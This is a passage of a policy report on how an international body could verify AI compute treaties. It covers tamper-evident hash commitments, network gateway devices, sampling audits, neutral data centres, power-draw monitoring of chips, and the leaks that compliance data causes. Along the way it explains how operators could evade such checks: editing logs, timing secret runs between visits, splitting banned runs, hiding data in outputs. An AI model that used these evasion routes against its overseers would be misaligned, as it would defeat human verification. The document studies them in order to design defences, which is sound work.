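In 2004 this system ran into trouble at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, where a state-owned company was preparing to start centrifuges that the Brazilian navy had developed. Brazil had put panels around the machines and would not let IAEA inspectors look behind them. It said that it was protecting its technology and that inspectors could learn all they needed by measuring the uranium that went in and came out. Some foreign experts suspected that Brazil wanted to hide where the design had come from. The IAEA's difficulty was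 that the panels could also hide a pipe carrying uranium past the points where inspectors measured it.

Inspectors visited in October, and the two sides settled in November. Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but let inspectors see the pipes and valves that connected them. Inspectors relied on that view and on measurements of the uranium instead of seeing the centrifuges. The plant opened in 2006.

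Brazil had to give up less than its refusal had suggested, and the IAEA got most of what it needed. A centrifuge's commercial secrets are mainly inside the casing, while a change to make weapons-grade uranium would probably show in the pipes or the gas. The Hexapartite negotiators had used the same distinction twenty years earlier.

Article 13 of the four-party agreement also lets a state arrange special procedures for nuclear material used to power submarines. Brazil, which is building a nuclear-powered submarine, opened talks with the IAEA on such an arrangement in 2022. Like Euratom's defence exclusion, this would remove some material from the normal checks, but the state must first agree the terms with the inspectorate.

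### Where uranium and computing differ

At a cluster, the file that inspectors need as evidence may also contain the secret. If a treaty limits only the size of training runs, inspectors can check the chip count, the meter and the job log and leave the training code alone, much as inspectors at Almelo left the rotors alone. If it bans training for a particular purpose, they need the code or the finished model, which X wants to protect, and panels could not hide these without also hiding the evidence.

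Since 1996, inspectors have also used cloth samples, on which a few particles can reveal that someone enriched uranium beyond the declared level, even after the gas has gone. Computation leaves no comparable trace on the chip, so inspectors of compute clusters depend on records that somebody chose to keep.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe civilian use as another obstacle in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* They write that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The contrast is weaker for enrichment, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, as Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* explains. Nuclear inspectors can still check the product, because uranium that is 90% uranium-235 is unmistakable, and the IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched from 20%. No instrument can determine whether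 a trained model is a medical model or a cyberweapon.

Inspectors can balance accounts of chip-hours much as they do for uranium. However, they can weigh a uranium cylinder themselves, whereas they depend on the operator's log to know how chip-hours were divided among jobs.

Surprise visits suffer most. Two hours' notice is useful at an enrichment plant because an operator would struggle to take out illicit pipes in that time, and the uranium dust would remain. An operator can stop a training job in seconds. Even without any notice, occasional visits would miss short runs. If inspectors made 14 visits a year at random times, the chance that at least one fell during a 32-day run would be

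1 − (1 − 32/365)¹⁴ ≈ 0.72

With four visits the chance drops to 31%. The whole cluster in H needs only seven hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and for a run that short the chance would be about 1% even with 14 visits. Some countries also bar unannounced access outside working hours. The cluster could do almost 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the 62 hours between six on a Friday evening and eight on a Monday morning.

### Nuclear methods that would still work

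Unannounced visits remain useful for checking anything that takes longer to change than the notice period. Moving thousands of servers or rewiring the links between them takes days. The body could photograph the racks and cabling when the cluster opens and leave the album on site under two seals, as at Urenco. Inspectors could then compare the cluster with the photographs to find new links or missing chips, without taking pictures of X's network design out of the country. They would still miss a change made only in software, such as a scheduler setting that lent the ministry's chips to X.

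The list of what inspectors check could also be modelled on nuclear inspections. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 IAEA tools with possible AI equivalents. The equivalent of a plant's itemised list of nuclear material would be a confidential inventory of chips, servers, memory and network equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no central authority exists to require it. The body could therefore use the IAEA comparison to decide what to ask for, but it would still need a treaty to require disclosure.

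An instrument that reports only yes or no could also work at a cluster, if the treaty requires a simple enough check. For example, a device on the links between X's racks and the ministry's might report only whether traffic had exceeded an agreed rate. Urenco's objections would apply to this device too. The partners would need to agree beforehand what happens after a false alarm, and inspectors would have to make sure that no cable bypassed it.

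People have long disagreed about how far to trust monitoring instruments. Peter Friend, then Urenco's head of safeguards and security, thought a competent inspector on site was more effective than complex remote monitoring, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Non-Technological Safeguards* (2009). Joshua Pollack, who wrote the post, added that resident inspectors get to know the few people in a country with the necessary skills and what they are working on. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer to start with continuous monitoring and use visits to follow up anomalies. They are probably right, because a training run, unlike a plant's pipes, can't be checked by eye. Pollack's point still holds for undeclared sites, because a resident inspector might well notice that half of X's engineers had stopped coming to work on the cluster before any meter registered a change.

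Hiring such inspectors would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on the most advanced AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Training may be easier to arrange. In August 2024 Urenco and the IAEA marked the creation of a centre at Capenhurst where inspectors can practise inside a retired enrichment plant, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Decommissioned enrichment plant gets second life as safeguards training center*. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so the partners in a pooled cluster could give the body an old section for its inspectors to practise on.

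The Hexapartite talks suggest how to get the partners to agree. A, B and H would each open their cluster more readily if rival clusters accepted the same visits, so the body would do better to negotiate one set of terms for all the clusters than to approach each site in turn. It should also expect the three to disagree with each other. The Dutch could threaten to settle alone because Almelo was on their territory, and H would have the same leverage over A and B, though not over X's code.

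## Records that cannot be changed afterwards and how they are checked

If inspectors enter the cluster in H five days after the warning, the operator has had five days to edit the job log. Daily copies in archives abroad would protect the log, but the owners would have to agree on who may open them. With a commitment, the operator keeps each record and sends the body a short fingerprint of it as soon as the record exists. The fingerprint is much smaller than a copy and needs no agreement on who may open it. If anyone changes the record later, it will no longer match the fingerprint.

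### How a commitment works

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. In a toy version, the log lists job 7 as using 90,000 chips for 32 days. The operator joins the figures into 79000032, divides by 97 and sends the body the remainder, 31. A year later the operator produces a log that lists only 60,000 chips for the job. The body divides 76000032 by 97, gets a remainder of 47, and knows that someone has changed the entry.

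With this toy function, about one false entry in 97 would match by chance. SHA-256, a real hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results (roughly 10⁷⁷), and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Each hash takes up 32 bytes, so ten years of daily hashes of the job log would fill about 117 kilobytes.

A hash does not reveal the record behind it, but a short record is easy to guess. The body could hash every plausible combination of chip count and duration until one matched. To prevent this, the operator can add a long random number to each record before hashing it and disclose that number only when the body demands the record.

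A matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the operator committed to it. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) explains this limit for AI work whose steps run on untrusted machines. A machine cannot alter or backdate a commitment, but it may have committed to an output it never produced or left out an unwanted one. Similarly, if an operator writes a false log entry and hashes it immediately, the entry will match the hash.

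### Taking the hashes from the wires

The body can rely less on the operator's honesty if the hashes come from the traffic on the cluster's cables instead of from its files. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a "Secure Gateway Device" for this, but they have not yet tested the design in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, some 2,500 times as much. They point out that commercial equipment already does similar work at full speed, for example when the German stock exchange timestamps its trading traffic.

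For a customer's question to a model, the full sequence would run like this:

1. The question arrives encrypted. A machine at the entrance to the data centre removes the internet encryption and passes the question to the device.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers that the operator and the body generate together. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message too.
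3. The device hashes the contents in groups of packets and sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the body along a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter, which divides the light without any electronics, gives the operator a copy of what the body receives.
4. The model's answer passes through the device on its way out, and the device hashes it in the same way. The operator stores the full question and answer.
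5. Later, the body picks some of the hashes and makes a record demand. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which hashes the data again.
6. If the hashes match, the facility reruns the work to see whether it produces the recorded answer, and tests it against the treaty's rules. The body learns the result without seeing the data.

The operator needs a good index to answer such a demand. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the model gives two answers, the first of 120 tokens and the second of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To reproduce that hash, the operator must send both questions and both answers to the facility.

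With the splitters, neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The operator can check that the body receives only hashes, and the body can check that nobody has altered them on the way. If the operator can account for enough hashes, the body can infer that the cluster had little time or capacity left for anything else.

The design depends on these assumptions:

- Every cable in and out of the cluster passes through such a device, and physical monitoring rules out radio and other hidden links.
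- Most of the traffic consists of a finished language model's answers to outside customers.
- The operator stores everything that went into a hash for as long as the agreement requires.
- Nobody needs to restrict what customers send in, since their questions can contain anything.
- Someone else builds and secures the facility that reruns the work, and solves the problem of exact reruns.

The assumption about traffic matters for X because its work in H is training. Its run could last 32 days with very little crossing the edge of the cluster except training data coming in and checkpoints going out. The device would make it harder to take the results of a secret run out of the cluster, but would not detect the run itself.

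Devices inside the cluster would capture more data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into six layers, each meant to give evidence even if the others fail: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A tap between servers might capture 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Nobody yet knows how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared code.

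Some information could still leak past the device at the edge of the cluster. A rerun may differ slightly from the original, and if the facility tolerates small differences, a dishonest operator could hide some data in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the worst case at about 40 megabits per second for a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity. The cluster in H is half that size, so its worst case would be about 20 megabits per second. At that rate, stealing a two-terabyte checkpoint would take a little over nine days, compared with 160 seconds over an unmonitored line.

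Storage should not be a serious obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the operator would store 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with 200 bytes of packaging around every token. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a cluster. The body would need 200 petabytes for its hashes if it received one per packet, or two petabytes if each hash covered 100 packets. Covering more packets with each hash also makes their contents harder to guess, since anyone can hash all 200,000 or so tokens that a model might put in a single packet.

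### How many records to demand

As with the search for tampered servers, the body can rely on a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, one random demand misses the false ones with probability 1 − p, and k demands all miss them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the operator misreports 0.1% of the records and the body makes 3,200 demands, the chance that at least one demand covers a misreported record is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%. This chance does not depend on the total number of records, so a cluster with ten times the traffic needs no more demands.

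On a pooled cluster, the body can often make fewer demands. Suppose a tenant with a tenth of the records misreports 1% of them, or 0.1% of the whole. If the body aims its demands at that tenant, it needs only 320 to have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.99³²⁰) of checking at least one misreported record. This saves work only when the body already has a reason to suspect someone. To cover ten equal tenants this well, it would again need 3,200 demands.

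A small tenant with a thousandth of the records would receive about three of 3,200 random demands, so if it misreported 1% of its records, it would escape detection about 97% of the time. To check small tenants more reliably, the treaty could set a minimum number of demands per tenant. The gateway would then need to hash each tenant's traffic separately. Otherwise a single hash might cover packets from two tenants, and a demand aimed at one would also bring the other's data into the facility.

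The formula also treats all records as equally important. If one of a million log entries were false, 3,200 demands would have a 0.3% chance of finding it, even if it hid the largest job of the year. Financial auditors deal with this by selecting invoices with probability proportional to their value, and the body could select log entries in the same way by chip-hours. A job that took up half of the cluster's logged time would then have a 50% chance of being selected on each draw.

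These figures assume that the facility recognises every false record it checks. If it recognised only half of them, and 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 demands would detect at least one about 80% of the time instead of 96%. The body must also choose which records to demand at random, after the operator has committed to them, so that nobody can prepare the right ones in advance. If the operator claims to have lost a record, the body at least knows which one is missing and its date.

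### A data centre that neither side controls

X won't want to send its training code to a data center that the body runs alone, but the body cannot rely on a rerun that X performs by itself. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues published at Oxford in July 2025, proposes a "neutral mutually verified data center" run by a third state or an international institution. The developer and the inspectors would both examine the hardware before use and monitor it afterwards, and normally nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed.

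Each side could also review the other's programs before they ran. The developer would supply its data in encrypted form, and the inspectors would supply their tests, parts of which they might want to keep secret. The facility would compare the data with the earlier commitments, run the tests, release the results and delete the data. Harack and colleagues suggest that either side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory if someone attacked the building. They also suggest placing such facilities in several countries, so that no host could gain influence by threatening to close its own.

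The data would still be readable inside the machines while they processed it. Harack and colleagues would protect it with confidential computing, a set of chip features that hide data even from the machine's owner and certify which program is running. The H100 chip already has these features. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more doubtful about them and notes that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technology. It describes a more physical alternative called a trusted cluster, in which the inspectors would provide and guard the machines in an inner room, while people the developer trusted would control the space around it and check everything that came out.

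If an automated test gives an unclear answer, Harack and colleagues would allow human assessors to look at agreed parts of the data and report a single yes or no on each question. An assessor's memory cannot be wiped like a computer's, so the researchers consider banning assessors from working for any state or leading AI company for some years. In the most extreme version, assessors would spend years living and working in an isolated location, which the researchers think would rarely be workable.

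This proposal has two parties, one developer and the inspectors, but H has three states, two companies and a ministry. If each had to approve everything that entered the facility, Y could block a check on X. It would be better to give the controls for each session only to the body and the tenant whose data is inside.

The partners could also build the facility into the pooled cluster, as a locked set of racks. Harack and colleagues see an advantage in this for large neutral data centres, because the data could be checked without leaving the building. In H it would be risky, because the host state could close the cluster and the facility together.

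They think construction could start now, but no publicly known security measures would reliably keep out a capable state. No such facility exists yet. Without one, the body could confirm that records are unchanged but would have no agreed place to examine their contents.

### Reruns that do not match

To check a training run, the facility would load one checkpoint, repeat the training steps that followed, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Suppose X saved 1,000 checkpoints, evenly spaced, during its run of 10²⁶ FLOP. One stretch between checkpoints would take 10²³ FLOP. A facility with 1,000 H100s working at 40% of peak speed would need about three days:

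10²³ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 2.9 days

Rerunning ten stretches would take a month. If 10% of the stretches were false, ten random reruns would have only a 65% chance of including at least one false stretch. The body could compare thousands of hashes but rerun only a few stretches of a large training run. Rerunning a finished model's answers takes far less compute.

Even when nobody cheats, rerunning a computation may give a different result. One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,008 rounds up to 1,010. AI chips add up huge numbers of terms in an order that can vary from run to run.

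*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six obstacles to repeating a finished model's answers exactly, with a remedy for each:

| Why the answers differ | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The software makes random choices | Record the starting values of the random number generator |
| The model handles a question differently depending on which others it processes at the same time | Rerun the whole batch of questions |
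| The chips add numbers in a different order | Use whole-number arithmetic, or hardware and software that fix the order |
| Numbers grow too large for the format | Use an overflow rule that does not depend on the order |
| The two computers round differently | Agree on one rounding procedure |
| A chip makes a rare error | Repeat the calculation |

Some developers already use systems that give the same result each time a computation is repeated. Google trained its first Gemini model on one, and Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that does this for one of its large models, apparently with little loss of speed. The facility would probably need the same type of chip as the cluster. One expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that imitating an AI chip in software would cost around 10,000 times as much as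 using the chip itself.

Rerunning whole batches is awkward when customers share a model. If the operator offered one model to users in A, B and H, a single batch might contain questions from all three countries, and answering a demand about one question would mean bringing the others into the facility too. The operator could avoid this by batching each country's questions separately, though this might use the chips less efficiently.

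A training run is harder to repeat than a model's answers. In the few published experiments, random differences between honestly recorded training runs were small compared with the signs of a false record. But a matching rerun shows only that the declared work could have produced the declared result. To rule out a record constructed afterwards, the facility needs further tests, which researchers have tried only on a limited scale. These tests are also less suited to models that learn by practising tasks, because such models generate much of their own training data during training.

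### Whose keys and for how long

In the gateway design, a single party stores the records and holds the keys. On a pooled cluster, the operator would store the data while X held the key. If X's traffic stayed encrypted inside the building, the device would hash the encrypted version. Both companies would then have to answer a demand for records, because the operator could prove that it had produced the right file but would be unable to decrypt it.

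X could also commit to its keys by sending the body a hash of each one when X starts using it. That would stop X from later producing a different key, but not from claiming to have lost the right one. Someone else therefore needs to hold a copy of each key, and each possible holder has drawbacks.

| Who can unlock X's records | If X refuses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| X alone | The body has only sealed files, with their sizes and times | X can block any check of the contents |
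| The operator | H can order the operator to unlock them | X must trust a company that A, B and H own |
| One neutral custodian | The custodian unlocks them under its contract | A single theft or bribe exposes everything |
| Any two of X, the body and a custodian | The body and the custodian unlock them together | The two could also do so without good reason |

The last arrangement seems the best for X and Y, especially if the shares of the key can be combined only inside the secure facility. Harack and colleagues note that a sender can encrypt a key so that only one particular machine can read it. The body and the custodian could therefore each send their share to the facility without either seeing the whole key. A's defence ministry would be unlikely to accept even this, so the body might have only sizes, times and hashes for the ministry's tenth of the cluster.

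Harack and colleagues also describe a system in which the data centre would encrypt a finished model before releasing it, using one key from the developer and another from the inspectors. X could not use its own model until the checks were over. It would then want to answer demands for records quickly, because it would have spent about $138 million on the run and might never get the model if the dispute never ended. That figure assumes 69.1 million chip-hours at $2 each, the rate that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses for an H100. Few developers would give an international body this power over them unless their competitors did the same.

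The partners must also decide how long to keep the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a few days might be enough for users' data when checks have found nothing wrong, partly because stored medical or intelligence data could leak and data protection law may forbid keeping it. That seems too short for training records. X's run lasted 32 days, so the operator would be deleting records of the start before the run had finished. Australia learned of the Medicare breach about twelve weeks after it happened, so a limit of a few days would have left no records to demand.

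Retention periods could vary by type of record. Hashes are small and reveal little, so the body could keep them indefinitely. The operator could keep job logs for several years and the content of customers' traffic for a few months, but would have to stop deleting them once the body announced an inquiry. After that, the operator could keep a random sample that the body had chosen from the hashes. A 1% sample of the 1,260 petabytes would be less than 13 petabytes.

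*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also describes an option in which large customers store their own data and submit it on demand. This would suit a ministry or hospital that did not want a foreign operator to keep its files. But the body would have to deal with one more party, which might also refuse to disclose the data.

### What the electricity shows

Commitments and reruns both rely on data that the operator or a tenant supplies. Electricity use provides independent evidence because chips draw power whenever they calculate. The sensor layer in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses meters to estimate the chips' total work and reruns to confirm the declared part, which leaves any remaining work unexplained.

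Even a small margin of error in such an estimate matters on a large cluster. If the body could account for the work in H only to within 5%, it could miss the work of 5,000 chips. Those chips could do 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in about six days, and reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in 58 days.

Two experiments in 2026 tried to learn more from the current that a single chip draws. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cable and trained a classifier to distinguish three kinds of work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a monitor using only recordings of declared work (running a finished model or idling), so that it would raise an alarm at anything else. He then tested it on other recordings,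 including some of disguised training.

| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One Nvidia H200 | One Nvidia H200 |
| Data | 930 recordings of five seconds, plus 680 of disguised training | 23.4 hours of recordings |
| AI models | 17, with 4 to 21 billion parameters | One, with 168 million parameters |
| Classes | Training, running a finished model, non-AI work | Declared work and everything else |
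| Results on undisguised work | 97% accuracy on models new to the classifier | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Results on disguised training | At least 99% caught for three methods; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule | All 188 hidden episodes caught, with a median delay of three seconds |
| Several tenants mixed? | No, one job per recording | No, though two processes shared the chip in some runs |

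Gargiulo and Kulp also report an F1 score of 0.955. This measure accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and it weights the three classes equally, so doing well on only the most common class would not produce such a high score. The classifier recognized training mainly by the step in which the software adjusts the model's parameters, which does not happen when a finished model answers questions. The four disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%. The probe took ten million readings a second, but the classifier did almost as well with 1/256 of them, so cheaper instruments might be enough.

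A chip can also report its own power use. Kimpson cites a study by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari that reached 98% accuracy using such reports on nine types of chip. But the operator controls the software that those reports pass through, whereas the inspectors would own the probe.

These are good results for one chip, but H has 100,000. If every chip had a monitor like Kimpson's and each raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to ignore single alarms and look for many at once, which a large secret run should produce. Nobody has tested this on a cluster, or on a chip that several tenants share. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the test included less than half an hour of a model answering questions, and the rest was idle time.

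The monitor also depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so inspectors would notice the mistake at once. Recordings contaminated with training were more dangerous, because the monitor could then miss hidden training. Kimpson concludes that inspectors should witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly test the monitor with training they know about.

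An alarm from this monitor means only that a chip did something undeclared. Even an undeclared weather simulation would set it off, so Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions before anyone alleges a violation. Inspectors could then demand the records for the same chips and the same minutes.

In H, the probes would be most useful on the ministry's 10,000 chips. If A declared that the ministry only ran finished models there, the body could test that claim without needing any keys or seeing any code, although A would still worry about what such detailed readings might reveal. The probes would be much less useful on X's chips, because X openly trains models on them. Neither experiment tried to distinguish a permitted training run from a banned one. To do that, the body would still need X's records and the keys to open them.

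## What compliance data reveals about a state's secrets

State A might object to power probes on its defence ministry's chips even if the ministry used them only for permitted work. Records that prove compliance can also help a rival plan an attack or judge State A's strength, so a government may withhold them even if it has committed no violation.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

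The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented many arms agreements. In their model, one state might secretly build weapons while another monitors it. The monitoring has to be good enough that cheating does not pay. If later gains count as much as immediate ones, this means:

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Let p be the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given period, and d the chance that monitors catch it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the state for complying, which the state loses if it is caught or if its new weapons become known. G is what it would gain from the weapons, and k is the cost of the project. With invented values of p = 0.2, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 2, the state's expected gain after the project's cost is 6 and its expected loss is 2 + 8d. The monitors therefore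 need at least a 50% chance of catching an unfinished project for the expected loss to match or exceed the gain.

The deal must also be safe for the inspected state. The more the monitoring state sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point it would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If that point is d = 0.7, the two sides can agree on any level of access between 0.5 and 0.7. If it is 0.4, no level satisfies both. In the model, the two sides could always find a deal if inspections revealed only whether the state was complying.

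Britain faced this choice between the world wars. France wanted inspections to verify limits on armies and air forces, but the Admiralty warned in 1932 that some British war stocks were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Britain was hiding weakness rather than forbidden weapons. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count in shipyards without inspections.

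Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in Cold War talks and in Iraq after 1991. Their cases are good evidence that governments refuse access because of this trade-off. But those governments also had other reasons to keep arming, so it is hard to say how often the trade-off alone prevented a deal.

The trade-off is usually worse when military and civilian work share a site. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on military affairs, applies later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to AI. They ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how widely each sector uses it. A fixed missile silo is easy to recognise, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Inspectors checking a fermenter may see valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons.

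American and Soviet negotiators faced both problems when they tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s and the 1980s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and American officials feared that inspections close enough to tell the difference would expose their military satellites. The two sides never agreed on a ban. X and the ministry use the same kind of chip in H, so inspectors would have to look closely to tell their work apart, and would then learn about both.

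### What a rival could learn about A's ministry

Suppose C is A's military rival and receives compliance data on the ministry's tenth of the cluster, but no code, files or results.

The chip count would give C an upper limit on what the ministry can do in a crisis. If C guesses that the ministry uses a model with a trillion parameters to read intercepted messages, each token takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP, so 10,000 chips at full speed can process at most

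10,000 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 5 million tokens per second

At 1,000 tokens a message, that is 5,000 messages a second, so C would know roughly how much false traffic would swamp the system. If the count doubled within a year, C would also see that the ministry was expanding.

Outage records would show what equipment the ministry's chips depend on. If 2,000 of them stopped together three times in a year, they probably share a power feed or a cooling unit. If they took six hours to restart each time, C would know how long an attack on that equipment might keep them out of action.

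C could use the network layout to guess what the chips are for. Fast links among all 10,000 chips suggest large training runs, while chips linked in many small groups suggest that they run finished models. A private line to another site might lead to the ministry's backup, and a cable to X's racks would suggest that the ministry uses X's models.

Job timing is probably the most sensitive compliance data. If the ministry used more than 9,000 chips on 20 days in two years, and 15 of those days fell in the week before a military operation, C could treat the next peak as a warning of an operation within a week. The warning would have about a 75% chance of being right, even if C didn't know what any job did.

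A could ask for monthly totals instead of hourly ones. If the ministry normally uses 6,000 chips, three days at 10,000 would add less than 7% to the month's total, and C might not notice. But 10,000 of the ministry's chips need only about 70 hours to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Both a banned run and preparations for an operation could look like three days at full load, so monthly totals would hide either.

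Removing the ministry's lines from the log would not help much either. Inspectors check the log against a chip-hour total, and anyone who has that total and the figures for X and Y can subtract to get the ministry's share.

A's objection is stronger for some records than for others. C may already have a fair estimate of the chip count from satellite images and suppliers' sales, but it would struggle to get hourly job times from outside the building. The risk from old data also grows over the years. War on the Rocks points out that a state has to consider what rivals might infer from stored records with future AI systems, as well as what they can infer now.

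### Data centres as military targets

Iran's attacks in 2026 showed that an enemy might use such information to choose targets. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that on 1 March drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. According to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was meant to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. An analysis from Georgia Tech finds it less clear that Iran aimed at the Bahrain site.

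Iran's later actions leave less doubt. On 31 March its Revolutionary Guards called 18 American companies "legitimate targets" over suspected support for American intelligence, according to Faye Simanjuntak, a fellow at the Asia Society. On 21 July Iran attacked Amazon's Bahrain site again and said it did so because Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report, counts at least five data centres that Iran or the United States had attacked by early August, including one in Iran. More than six months after the first strikes, Amazon's damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

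Iran could find these buildings without an inspector's report because large data centres are hard to hide, but it is harder to know which ones do military work. Andrew Reddie, a Berkeley professor quoted by Egypt Independent, says they don't carry a sticker for military data. A treaty register that listed some clusters under special national security rules would label them. Amazon doesn't usually disclose how many data centres it has, and when one fails it can often move the work to another. A complete register would show an enemy where that work might go.

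Technical details would also help an attacker. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, says that destroying some of the chillers that cool a data centre can take the whole site offline. C could learn from the ministry's outage records which chillers to hit.

### How American intelligence used the Iraq inspections

A would also have to trust the body to keep A's data from C. The record of the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq's weapons from 1991, gives A good reason to worry.

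*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that the United States had intermittently listened to the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's closest security forces for nearly three years. In 1996 and 1997, UNSCOM inspectors carried the listening equipment, and couriers took the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation and wanted it because it could show how Iraq was hiding weapons.

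Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States gave UNSCOM only the part of the material that concerned disarmament and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that the material had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes on Iraq. American officials blamed Iraq, because the same organisations guarded both the illegal weapons and the regime.

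In March, Gellman (1999) described a second operation, which the United States had kept from UNSCOM's leaders. UNSCOM watched more than 300 Iraqi sites with cameras and other monitoring equipment, and in March 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas inside the relays to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave messages, most of which had nothing to do with banned weapons.

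The American government confirmed the first operation, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relays apart and should have found the antennas. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known.

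Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and obstructed inspections mainly to protect Saddam Hussein. The office that hid the programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning how he was protected. Iraq let no inspectors back until November 2002. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

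Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq and the United States would have avoided the war if inspections had posed no risk to the regime. Nobody can test that, but the case is a strong reason to examine a state's claim that inspections threaten its security before treating its refusal as proof of a violation.

### Giving only a compliance answer

War on the Rocks proposes a monitoring standard called filterability. Under this standard, monitors should be able to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

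For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Coe and Vaynman credit such limits on inspections with making the treaty possible, although the negotiators understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

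At the cluster in H, a program could read the ministry's log and report once a month whether any job had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. C would learn nothing about outages or ordinary peaks. But if the body could choose its own questions, it could use yes-or-no answers to work out exactly how many chips the ministry was using. It could ask whether the number was above 5,000, then above 2,500 or 7,500 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Fourteen answers would be enough, because they can distinguish 2¹⁴ (16,384) possibilities.

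The treaty would therefore have to fix the questions in advance, but this would also help anyone trying to cheat. If the program checked each job separately, the ministry could split a banned run into two jobs of 6 × 10²³ FLOP and pass a checkpoint between them. To catch this, the program would need to read the files that connect the jobs, and A would have to trust it with much more sensitive material.

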